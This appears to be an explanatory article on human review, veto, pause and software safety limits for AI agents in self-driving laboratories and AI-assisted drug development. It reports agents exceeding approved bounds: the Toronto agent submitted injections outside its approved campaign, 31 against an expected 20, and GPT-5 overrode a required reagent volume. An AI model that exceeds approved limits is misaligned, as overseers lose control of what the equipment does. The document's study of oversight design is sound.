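# Human oversight, veto and pause mechanisms in autonomous laboratory and drug-development systems

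## What autonomous laboratories do and where people can intervene

In a self-driving laboratory, also called an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. Researchers use these laboratories to look for medicines, battery materials and industrial catalysts. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person examine, refuse, halt or correct what the system does. Drug development also needs this oversight, because similar software now helps to pick a drug's biological target, design the molecule and forecast the results of clinical trials.

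In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of autonomous laboratories to DENDRAL, a 1960s program that used fixed rules to predict chemical structures from instrument readings, and to the robots that analytical chemists were adopting by the 1980s. A newer component is the agent, an AI system, usually built around a language model, that plans steps and uses tools or instruments to carry them out.

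### The cycle, and who chooses the next experiment

Chemists describe the search for a useful molecule as a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. Suppose a team wants a small molecule that binds to one disease-related protein but not to others. Software designs a batch of candidate structures. Robots make them by mixing the starting materials in parallel, and an instrument tests how tightly each product binds to the protein. A model then analyses the measurements to learn which structural features helped, and designs the next batch. The University of Toronto runs a medicinal chemistry laboratory this way. Its instruments measure binding in the crude reaction mixture, without a purification step, so the models get data sooner.

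A laboratory with robots is autonomous only if software chooses the steps they carry out. If the steps are fixed, the laboratory is merely automated. An arm that takes every plate to the same reader in the same order is an example of automation, while a program that decides which twenty molecules to make tomorrow makes the system autonomous. *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, quotes a scientist there: "Robots give you automation, but AI gives you autonomy." The difference matters for oversight because one careful check of a fixed script, whose author made every choice in advance, can cover a thousand runs, whereas an autonomous system keeps making choices after the person has gone home.

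People limit those choices by picking the question, stocking the reagents and installing the instruments. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best current systems "fenced-in explorers". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, puts this arrangement at level 3. At that level, the software runs a campaign, which is a series of experiments towards one objective under one set of limits. It selects and runs the experiments and updates its model, but only within a question and a range of experiments that people defined beforehand. At level 2, people still do much of the selecting and approving.

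Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a post from October 2026, describes a system of this sort, with agents that design molecules and learn from tests on laboratory robots. According to the science reporter 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the software keeps a digital copy of the bench and checks each planned step for collisions, empty pipettes and mismatched containers before instructing the robot. In one screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that it did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and the next round went better. Checks on collisions and containers cannot catch this kind of mistake, because the error was in interpreting the result. Google's scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

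There is reason to expect people to keep choosing experiments for a while. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a computer can often check a candidate answer with almost no time or expense. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps the record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

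Published descriptions make it hard to tell how much people still do in autonomous laboratories. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes, bakes and scans powders overnight. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the run halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the fault. Wu and colleagues place this laboratory at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where people intervene only minimally. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites it as an example of the fifth, where there is no human supervision. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, holds that full autonomy is out of reach for present systems.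 The need for a student to step in suggests that the fourth level describes the A-Lab more accurately.

A count of decisions is more informative than a level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the ratio

$$R_{\rm H} = \frac{N_{\rm gate}}{N_{\rm decision}}$$

where $N_{\rm gate}$ is the number of points at which the system must wait for a person and $N_{\rm decision}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A campaign with 200 such decisions and 10 compulsory gates scores 0.05. The ratio has an obvious weakness, since a gate that a tired chemist clicks through counts as much as one where the chemist reads the plan. But it does force a builder to say where the gates are, and at scale that is the real design problem. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, by Scientific American's account, and nobody is going to approve those one at a time.

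### From a designed molecule to a treated patient

A molecule that does well in laboratory tests is still years away from reaching patients. The development of rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, illustrates most of the steps in between. The disease scars the lungs, and median survival is about two to four years after diagnosis. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. The decisions to watch for are patient-facing ones, which change what a patient or trial participant receives or is exposed to.

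Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the early stages in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. One program ranked possible targets using patients' tissue data, networks of interacting genes and the scientific literature, and put an enzyme named TNIK first. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in that enzyme. The team made and tested those that looked novel, drug-like and feasible to synthesise. The first good binders were poor medicines because liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs, and they barely dissolved. Further rounds produced rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began. None of these decisions directly affected patients, and a bad one wasted money and reagents.

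Next, in mice with chemically damaged lungs, the compound cut the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at the higher ones. Experiments like this test whether a drug works, while animal safety studies examine which organs it harms as the dose rises and how much a person could safely take the first time. Software can help predict such harms, but the choice of a first human dose relies on the animal results, so an error in them can affect the dose a person receives.

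The first decision that directly affected people was to give healthy participants a single intravenous dose of 100 micrograms of the compound. Researchers then ran a phase I trial, the stage that tests mainly for safety, in 78 healthy volunteers. Single doses rose from 10 to 120 milligrams across successive groups, and other volunteers took 30 to 120 milligrams daily for a week. Each increase exposed people to a higher dose, whereas a laboratory agent that picks too high a concentration spoils a plate of samples.

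Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks in a phase IIa trial, an early test in people with the disease. Average lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because each of the four groups had only about eighteen patients and the trial's primary aim was to test safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, which comes from outside the company, lists liver toxicity among the rare side effects. Such a finding can lead someone to lower a dose, take a patient off the drug or stop a trial.

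In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in phase III, the large trial that comes before an application for approval. The company plans to enroll 320 patients for 52 weeks in a trial led by Professor Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital. It uses software to predict trial outcomes, but AI appears to play little part in running the trial. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". The trial randomly assigns patients to drug or placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they receive. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI makes it faster to find a drug candidate, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company hopes for approval in September 2030.

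Most candidates never get that far. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, drawing on figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that about 70% of drugs advance from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, although people dispute how much of its discovery was due to AI. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the agency's decision in mid-March 2027.

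Manufacturing starts long before approval because trial participants need the drug. Medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules meant to ensure that each batch has the required quality. AI can monitor the process and flag unusual readings. The decision to release a batch directly affects patients, as do the regulator's decision to approve the drug and the doctor's decision to prescribe it, though the patient can still refuse it.

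### Review, veto, pause and emergency stop

People can intervene at many points in this sequence. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must act before a decision takes effect, while in a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself and a person watches and can intervene. For any control in either arrangement, it helps to ask when the person acts, what happens if they do nothing, and what can still be undone.

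| Control | When the person acts | What silence means | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review: a person examines a plan, an action or a result | Before or after | Depends on the rule attached to the review | Everything beforehand; afterwards, mostly records and conclusions |
| Veto: the power to refuse a proposed action so that it does not happen | Before | No at an approval gate; yes if the system proceeds unless someone objects | Everything, since nothing has happened yet |
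| Pause: a halt from which work can resume after a person decides | During | The run continues until someone pauses it, then waits | Steps not yet taken |
| Emergency stop: a control that halts or blocks action at once and stays in force until a person releases it | During | The run continues until someone triggers the stop, then stays blocked | Steps not yet taken, often at the cost of the samples in progress |

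The effect of silence is the easiest of these to overlook. Two systems can both give a person a veto but treat an unread message differently. An approval gate is a point that the system cannot pass until an authorised person agrees, so an unread message counts as a refusal. If the system instead announces that a run will start in ten minutes unless someone objects, an unread message counts as consent.

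A system can also escalate, which means it halts itself when a set condition is met and hands the decision to a person. The A-Lab does this when a rack jams, and if the student sleeps through the alert, the run stays paused. A pause is harmless only if the equipment and materials are in a safe state, meaning people can leave them alone without causing harm. A jar of dry powder on a tray is in a safe state, but a flask of half-mixed reactants may not be.

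Some faults are easy to undo. Wu and colleagues had operators steer a robot arm remotely, using a camera on its wrist, to pick up a fallen vial. Records can also be corrected. Outside researchers questioned whether dozens of materials that the A-Lab team reported in 2023 were really new, and a correction followed. There is no comparable way to undo a 120-milligram dose of an experimental drug once a volunteer has swallowed it.

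Approval before an action and supervision during it fail in different ways. Suppose a robot is to drip a reagent into a flask, where the reaction gives off heat that a cooling jacket removes. A chemist reads and approves the plan in the morning, but the coolant pump fails that night. The approval was correct but no longer helps, because the chemist judged a plan in which the pump worked. A person watching the thermometer could stop the drip in time. *Safe-SDL* notes that traditional safety rules assume such a person is present, and gives the example of a trained chemist who recognises the start of a runaway reaction. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists more everyday ways for biological experiments to depart from the plan, including contamination, sample mix-ups and failures that give no sign.

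If the pump works but the plan combines two chemicals that release a toxic gas on contact, the supervisor sees the robot follow the plan exactly and learns of the problem when the gas alarm sounds. Stopping the robot then prevents the next addition but doesn't remove the gas already in the room. A chemist reviewing the plan before the run would have had hours to notice the dangerous combination.

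### Who requires the control

The people who build and run a laboratory mostly decide whether it has either safeguard. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* judges full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities that many research groups share, where failures are costly and experiments vary widely, but this recommendation from researchers is not binding. Shared rules for cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are still being developed. Scientific American reports that a team at the US National Science Foundation is trying to set standards for hardware, software and data. Workplace-safety and biosafety law applies to autonomous laboratories as it does to any other, but an engineer who finds an approval gate tedious can often remove it in an afternoon.

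In medicine, many controls are legal duties that fall on named people or on bodies independent of the company. An ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts. A regulator can refuse the trial or stop it through what the FDA calls a clinical hold. The sponsor, the company or institution legally responsible for the trial, must answer for how it runs. Depending on the country, a named person or a designated quality unit decides whether each batch leaves the factory. Insilico Medicine cannot waive these controls, even if they slow the development of rentosertib. The division between medicine and laboratories is not absolute, since sponsors adopt some trial safeguards by choice, and a university or funder can impose conditions on a laboratory that its builders would not have chosen.

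## Approving an experiment before it runs

An approval gate works only if the robot then does what the person approved. In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a policy review from the US non-profit MITRE Corporation, Tobias and Wahab (2025) want people who know the experiment to review and approve every plan and all the code that will run, and to be responsible for the experiment's safety.

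### From a draft to a locked plan

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that researchers can use to program Big Kahuna, a robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that mixes, heats and stirs chemicals in trays of vials. In the simplest test, the request is for eight samples of naphthalene in methanol, each containing 5 to 50 milligrams of naphthalene, capped and then shaken for ten minutes. The agents ask about anything unclear, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials and draft the steps in a fixed format.

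Software then turns the draft into instrument commands. AutoLabs does this mostly with rule-based code, because a language model can still make mistakes in a long hardware file after several rounds of revision. Panapitiya and colleagues report that fixed rules translated the steps with perfect accuracy. Because the rules always translate the same steps the same way, a chemist who has checked the steps doesn't also have to check the commands, as someone would if a language model wrote them afresh each time.

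Next, a person reviews the plan. Few chemists can read a hardware file, so Tobias and Wahab ask developers to add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. They expect the reviewer to consider how the experiment mixes, handles and disposes of its materials, and what happens after a spill. But a summary can leave out the one setting that is wrong. If the agent that wrote the plan also writes the summary, it will probably repeat any misunderstanding.

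Once the person agrees, the system locks the approved version. Tobias and Wahab want strict separation between parts of the system so that nothing can alter the plan or the code afterwards. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. They recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it holds, and checking it again before execution, because another user may have taken over the instrument or moved the sample since the approval. They also rule out letting an agent reuse a remembered approval for a later action, or letting a script or second agent reach the same equipment by a route that skips the conditions.

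Any change to an approved plan needs new approval. If a chemist approved heating a tray to 40 degrees and the agent later proposes 60, the new version must be submitted for approval, and the robot follows the old version or waits until someone responds. Developers can easily forget to build this re-approval step, and the Toronto laboratory described below had not built it.

### How much one approval covers

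A laboratory can require human approval for every action, for a whole plan, or only for the limits within which the agent chooses its own experiments.

Du and colleagues recommend that agent programs let an operator approve individual actions that change an instrument's state or can't be undone. The operator sees the command and its settings and approves it before it runs. In one session at Argonne, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, fitted a line to it, calculated the centre and issued a single scan command with those coordinates. An operator could check that command in seconds. The same scan would be much harder to judge as a string of separate commands to motors, shutters and a detector, and Du and colleagues advise against giving agents such low-level commands.

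Approving every action requires a person to stay at the screen for the whole run. It also works only if someone has built the approval step in the right place. BAIT MCP, a server that passes an agent's requests to Argonne's instruments, deliberately has no approval step. Du and colleagues argue that approval belongs in the agent program, where the operator works, and that separate approval steps in every server would behave inconsistently and out of the operator's sight. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that if someone connects BAIT MCP to an agent program without an approval step, the hardware moves without review. They also report swapping agent programs repeatedly, and each swap could remove the approval step.

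Approving a whole plan at once requires less of the operator. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for agents that run complex equipment. Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, which leaves few natural points for a person to intervene. An Osprey agent instead writes the complete plan before it uses any tool. The operator can then approve the plan, edit it or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state while it waits.

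Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses Osprey in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. In one test, a user asked how the beam's size changed as magnet assemblies opened and closed. The agent had to look up three days of past magnet settings, write a script to move the magnets through 30 positions in each direction, run it and plot the result. Preparation alone would typically take an expert a couple of hours. If the operator had needed to approve every action, they would have faced about sixty prompts for each magnet assembly instead of one plan to read.

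The operator could not check the script when reading the plan, because the agent had not yet written it. The script's range depended on past settings that the agent still had to look up. Osprey can therefore stop a second time and show the operator newly written code before running it.

Osprey's approvals are optional. An operator can turn on plan review during a session by typing a command, and a laboratory that wants no oversight can run the framework fully automatically. The Advanced Light Source requires explicit approval for every step that controls the machine. The level of oversight therefore depends on each facility's settings. Argonne now runs Osprey on its own accelerator and relies heavily on narrow permissions. Most uses there only read data, and where an agent can change a setting, the software checks the change against a list of permitted channels and limits.

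The third form of approval covers a whole campaign. A person approves the limits, such as which samples the agent may use, by what method and how many times, and the agent then makes decisions within those limits without asking again.

| What the person approves | Human time | What the agent decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One decision per action, with someone present throughout | Which action to propose next |
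| A whole plan | One careful reading per plan, and another if the agent writes new code along the way | How to draft the plan and, after approval, how to carry out its steps |
| A campaign's limits | One decision at the start, then only exceptions | Which experiments to run, in what order, which to repeat and how to interpret them |

### A campaign under approved limits in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial of campaign approval at the University of Toronto. The agent proposed an experiment to find which oxidant best converts p-toluidine, a simple chemical, into an organic dye, and chemists reviewed the proposal. The experiment compared six oxidant systems in four amounts each, plus four controls, for a total of 28 wells on one plate. People then prepared the reactions by hand.

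Once the plate was ready, the agent's main job was to choose wells, one at a time, to send to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and measures the mass of its components. The agent interpreted each result before choosing the next well. The stakes were low because a poor choice wasted only a tiny injection of sample and some instrument time, and no choice could start a new reaction.

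To begin the campaign, the agent turned the researcher's request into a card with approve and deny buttons. The approved limits set the objective, the measure of success, the wells the agent could use, the measurement method, the injection volume and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. Software then checked each submission against the limits, and nobody had to sign off individual injections. The researcher could still withdraw permission or stop the agent.

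The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room. A tool call is a request to software to do something, such as open a file, find a peak in a measurement or submit a well. The software refused or deferred 12 of the 465 calls.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled agent execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
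| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Submissions competing for the instrument |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending two injections on one well by mistake |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs in the queue |

Only the first of these refusals made the agent wait for a person's permission. The agent posted its request in the project's chat room, where the researcher could review it and enable execution. The other eleven refusals prevented duplicates and collisions. The software did not check for dangerous chemistry, so none of the refusals concerned it. Twelve refusals in 465 tool calls is not a useful rate of misbehaviour, because most of the calls never touched the instrument. Ten of the refusals came when the agent was submitting wells, and 31 of its submissions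 went through over the whole study.

The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. One approval at the start covered this work. If every injection had needed its own approval, work would have stopped at the first of those 13 wells until the researcher came back.

The campaign was not a demanding test of the limits, however. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the log, so the software had nothing to refuse for at least seven and a half hours of the long stretch. The agent did not attempt an unapproved method or go over its budget. It is still unknown how well the limits would hold against an agent that tried harder to exceed them.

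The agent could also use the instrument without an approval card, because the switch that gives it permission to act lets it submit single injections directly. It submitted 11 of these before the researcher approved the campaign, and they did not count towards the campaign's limit. The agent submitted 31 injections in total, though someone who approves 20 might reasonably expect no more than that.

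The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as failed sample transfers. It found that the well with the highest of the four amounts of potassium permanganate made the most dye. An independent analysis of the same measurements, done in the instrument maker's software, also ranked that well first, and three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product. The results for three of the other oxidants were too close to rank.

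The injection limit on the card can also change how the agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the finished measurements in 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent saw a well's result only after choosing that well. With a limit of eight or more injections, it identified the best condition every time. It typically reached that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When the limit was 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. An approver who sets a high limit as a precaution may therefore get a slower search, although the evidence is weak because Liu and colleagues ran only one campaign with a limit of 28.

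### The limit that changed after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without passing through the approval card.

Nothing went wrong as a result. The researcher had the authority to approve the change, and the campaign used 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. Sixteen were on wells the agent had not yet measured, and four were repeats. The instruction to measure every well mattered more than the injection limit, because the agent could no longer skip wells and could choose only the order and the repeats.

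The software enforced whatever limit the record contained, whether or not anyone had approved it, so it could not distinguish the researcher's edit from a typing mistake or a change by a colleague or an intruder. Liu and colleagues gave the agent no permission to change its own limits, but the safeguard also depended on everyone else leaving the record alone. The edit also weakens the audit trail, the protected record of who did what and on whose authority. Someone who reads the files later may find an approval for 20 injections, a campaign with a limit of 30, and no signature authorizing the increase.

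The practice that Du and colleagues recommend would catch such an edit. If the system kept a separate copy of the approved limits and compared it with the campaign record before each injection, the first submission after the edit would fail until someone approved the new version. A stricter lock alone would have left the researcher with a campaign that no longer fitted the question, and people in that position tend to look for a workaround. The interface therefore also needs an amendment form for requesting approval, with the old limit shown beside the new one. The researcher could have filled it in within a minute.

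### Checking designs with software at OpenAI and Ginkgo

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria to make a protein without living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed the reaction mixtures, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston prepared and measured them.

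The laboratory ran 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds in six months. The cheapest of the top mixtures made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the best published figure of $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

A reviewer spending one minute on each mixture would have needed 492 hours to read them all. Instead, software checked each design against a data schema, a formal description of what a valid design must contain, and rejected any that didn't fit. Ginkgo's schema covered the plate layout, the controls, the number of repeats, the available reagents and the permitted volume of each. Because some designs failed the check, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as the team needed.

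The team then chose among the valid designs by score or at random. In the first three rounds, a second language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored each design. The scores had no obvious connection with quality, as some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model to approve another's experiments.

Two flawed plates passed the checks, and the team discovered the problems only after running them. On one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the mixtures exceeded their intended total volume. The team added a rule to prevent this. On the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well received only glucose and ribose. Any biochemist who looked at the plate would have noticed that these two sugars cannot make a protein.

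Two plates in 480 is a low failure rate, and little was lost. Both mistakes were easy to recognise afterwards, but an error that only lowered the yield could look like an ordinary poor result.

*AEGIS* (2026) presents a checking tool for low-cost pipetting robots and gives another example of a valid instruction that ruins an experiment. A robot may use the same pipette tip for a sample containing DNA and then for a control that must contain none. The instructions are correctly formatted, but the tip can carry DNA into the control and make it useless. AEGIS therefore checks a protocol against the rules of the particular test as well as those of the software.

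Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that drove the instruments. They also adjusted reagents that the machines dispensed unevenly, tested some reagents by hand and bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested. Smith and colleagues describe this work in their methods, but say that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. Between the third and fourth rounds, the team improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best result. Performance jumped in the next round, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from these other changes.

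The protocols and the schema were the most important human work for oversight. People decided in advance what the robots could do, and GPT-5 could vary only the recipe. This resembles approving a campaign's limits, with many of the limits written into the code. The arrangement suited this experiment because a bad recipe only wasted a plate. If the ingredients were dangerous, the schema would also need safety rules.

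### AutoLabs and the expert who checks it

AutoLabs operates on a much smaller scale and keeps an expert closely involved. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the Big Kahuna robot can spend weeks working out how it should perform an experiment. AutoLabs is meant to shorten their discussions.

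Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each. The experiments ranged from the naphthalene samples to a timed reaction with two sets of vials. No person helped in this part of the study, and an automatic reply told the agents to use their best judgement. The researchers compared the results with correct procedures they had written. The version that was most accurate on chemical amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range of correct amounts. On complex experiments, models designed for step-by-step reasoning cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85%. The tests used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind current models, so today's error rates are probably lower.

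The weaker model often listed the right steps with the wrong quantities. In one experiment it treated a 1% solution of an ingredient as the pure ingredient, which could leave a vial with a hundredth of the intended amount. A reviewer who checks only that each step is present and in order would approve that plan.

AutoLabs checks its own work, and then a person reviews the final plan before the robot runs it. In one mode, an agent checks the procedure against a list of common mistakes, such as using the wrong set of vials. In another, it rereads the whole procedure up to five times, stopping when it finds no more errors. The user also chooses hardware options, such as the size of the pipette tip.

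*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an expert systems engineer improved the results considerably but still overlooked some mistakes, including missing stirring speeds, vial cap settings applied to the wrong plate, and an unwanted delay that disabled a timed experiment. When users without that expertise answered the system's clarifying questions, the plans were less accurate than when the system proceeded without their input. An approval gate that accepts any available person's answer may therefore add little, or even do harm.

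The physical evidence is also limited. According to Rock-Torcivia, the robot fully carried out two of the five experiments. Its instructions loaded correctly every time for the first four, with occasional problems for the fifth. PNNL announced that AutoLabs successfully translated all five into steps for the robot, but this does not mean the robot completed them.

Heather Job, the PNNL systems engineer who operates Big Kahuna and helped develop AutoLabs, expects human experts to guide the overall strategy while the agent "manages the granular implementation and validation". The mistakes the expert missed were in those details. Until the agent handles them reliably, someone who knows the robot has to check the stirring speeds, cap settings and delays before a run.

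## Refusing hazardous experiments through software limits and expert screening

An instruction can be fully specified and still be dangerous. A heating block that reaches 150 degrees will carry out the command "Heat the sealed vial to 120 degrees" whatever the vial contains. If it contains methanol, which boils at about 65 degrees, the pressure rises and the vial may burst. *Safe-SDL* calls this problem the syntax-to-safety gap. A language model can write commands that a machine accepts but cannot reliably predict what they will do to the materials.

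Whether a command is safe often depends on what happened earlier. Adding 5 millilitres of liquid to a 10-millilitre vial is fine if the vial is empty, but not if it is already full. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that nobody can judge such a command from the code alone, because its safety depends on the current state of the bench. The order of steps also matters, even when the liquids and amounts are the same. Chemists dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding it slowly to water, because water poured into the acid can boil and spit. According to *Molecular LLM Agents*, a single wrong command about temperature or the order of reagents can cause a fire, an explosion or an injury.

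The Toronto software that refused 12 of its agent's requests would not have caught any of these mistakes, because it checked permissions, duplicates and queues. Software can refuse a hazardous command only if it tracks the laboratory's current state and has rules defining which states are off limits.

### Defining the permitted region

*Safe-SDL* takes its starting point from self-driving cars. Their engineers define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as dry weather on a motorway. For a laboratory, the equivalent is a set of permitted states. A state $x$ is a long list of values that includes temperatures, pressures, the position of each robot arm, the contents of each container and how far the procedure has got. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible states, the permitted region is

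$$\mathcal{C} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : c_i(x) \le 0,\ i = 1, \dots, m\}$$

Each of the $m$ functions $c_i$ is a rule, written so that a positive value means a violation. Suppose a mixture must stay at or below 80 degrees in a flask that holds 50 millilitres. The rules are $c_1 = T - 80$ and $c_2 = V - 50$, where $T$ is the temperature and $V$ is the volume. At 78 degrees and 40 millilitres, they give −2 and −10, so the state is inside the region. At 78 degrees and 55 millilitres, the volume rule gives 5, so the state is outside the region even though the temperature is acceptable.

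Other rules can keep incompatible chemicals apart, bar the robot arm from certain spaces or fix the order of steps. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes an early system, CLAIRify, that constrained the order of steps in its chemical plans. A laboratory can also turn legal limits into rules, such as a fire code's limit on the amount of flammable solvent in one room.

Software limits do not block a hazard that nobody thought to specify. *Safe-SDL* lists several kinds of incident from working laboratories, including reactions that overwhelmed the cooling, robot collisions, and the mixing of incompatible reagents after a system misidentified a material. It attributes most of them to gaps in the rules, missing sensors or poor checking of AI-written procedures, but does not give the number of incidents or name the laboratories.

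The rules also fail if the software is wrong about what the flask contains. In one AI-directed synthesis, the reaction made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system carried on and ended up with a complex mixture. Only the experiment was lost, but a safety rule that relied on the same measurement would have checked the wrong chemical. The laboratory responded by adding nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass.

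### Checking an operation in six steps

A laboratory needs a procedure that applies its rules before the equipment moves. *Safe-SDL* proposes a protocol modeled on database transactions, such as a bank transfer that either goes through completely or leaves both accounts unchanged. In the paper's example, a planner tries to inject all of a catalyst into a reactor at once to finish the reaction quickly.

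In the create step, the planner submits its request, and the system logs it together with the planner's reasoning. In the read step, the system locks the reactor so that no other program can send it conflicting commands, and records the current sensor readings. Next, the system simulates the request in a digital twin, a computer model that it keeps matched to the real equipment. The simulation covers the whole operation, because a mixture that starts and finishes at a safe temperature may reach a dangerous one in between. For the catalyst, the simulation predicted a spike to 300 degrees Celsius, more than the reactor's cooling could handle.

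The test step compares the predicted path with the rules. Here the software refused the command and prompted the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which gave the heat time to escape, and this version passed.

The system sends commands to the hardware only in the do step. It compares the sensor readings with the prediction as the operation runs, and aborts if they diverge too far. In the confirm step, it checks that the equipment has reached the intended state and releases the lock. Without this check, an error could carry over into the next plan. For example, if a valve stuck and no catalyst entered the reactor, the records would still show a full dose.

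Unlike a database transaction such as a bank transfer, an experiment cannot be undone partway through once materials start to mix. A robot that aborts after dripping in catalyst for ten minutes cannot take the catalyst back out. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the simulation and the test before anything moves.

Both depend on a good model of the reaction. According to *Safe-SDL*, simple models should give an answer in under a second for familiar operations. A new reaction needs detailed simulation, and until experiments show how much heat it releases, the laboratory has to assume the worst case and keep its limits strict. This is awkward for laboratories that exist to find new reactions, because their simulations will be least reliable for those reactions.

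### Limiting a heater while it runs

*Safe-SDL* adds a further layer, called a control barrier function, that works throughout the operation. This is needed because a state can be inside the permitted region but about to leave it, such as a mixture at 79.9 degrees with the heater on full. The function measures the remaining margin, and a filter limits how fast any command can use it up.

A heater is the simplest example. Let $u$ be the heater setting and $T_{\rm env}$ the temperature of the room. The temperature of the mixture changes at the rate

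$$\frac{dT}{dt} = a u - b(T - T_{\rm env})$$

where $a$ is the strength of the heater and $b$ describes how quickly heat escapes. The safety margin is $h = T_{\max} - T$, the number of degrees left below the limit. The filter allows this margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how cautious the filter is. Because $T_{\max}$ is fixed, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so $dh/dt = -dT/dt$. Substituting the heater equation and solving for $u$ gives the highest setting the filter will pass:

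$$u \le \frac{b(T - T_{\rm env}) + \gamma(T_{\max} - T)}{a}$$

The term $b(T - T_{\rm env})$ replaces the heat the mixture loses to the room, and $\gamma(T_{\max} - T)$ allows some further warming, which falls to zero at $T_{\max}$.

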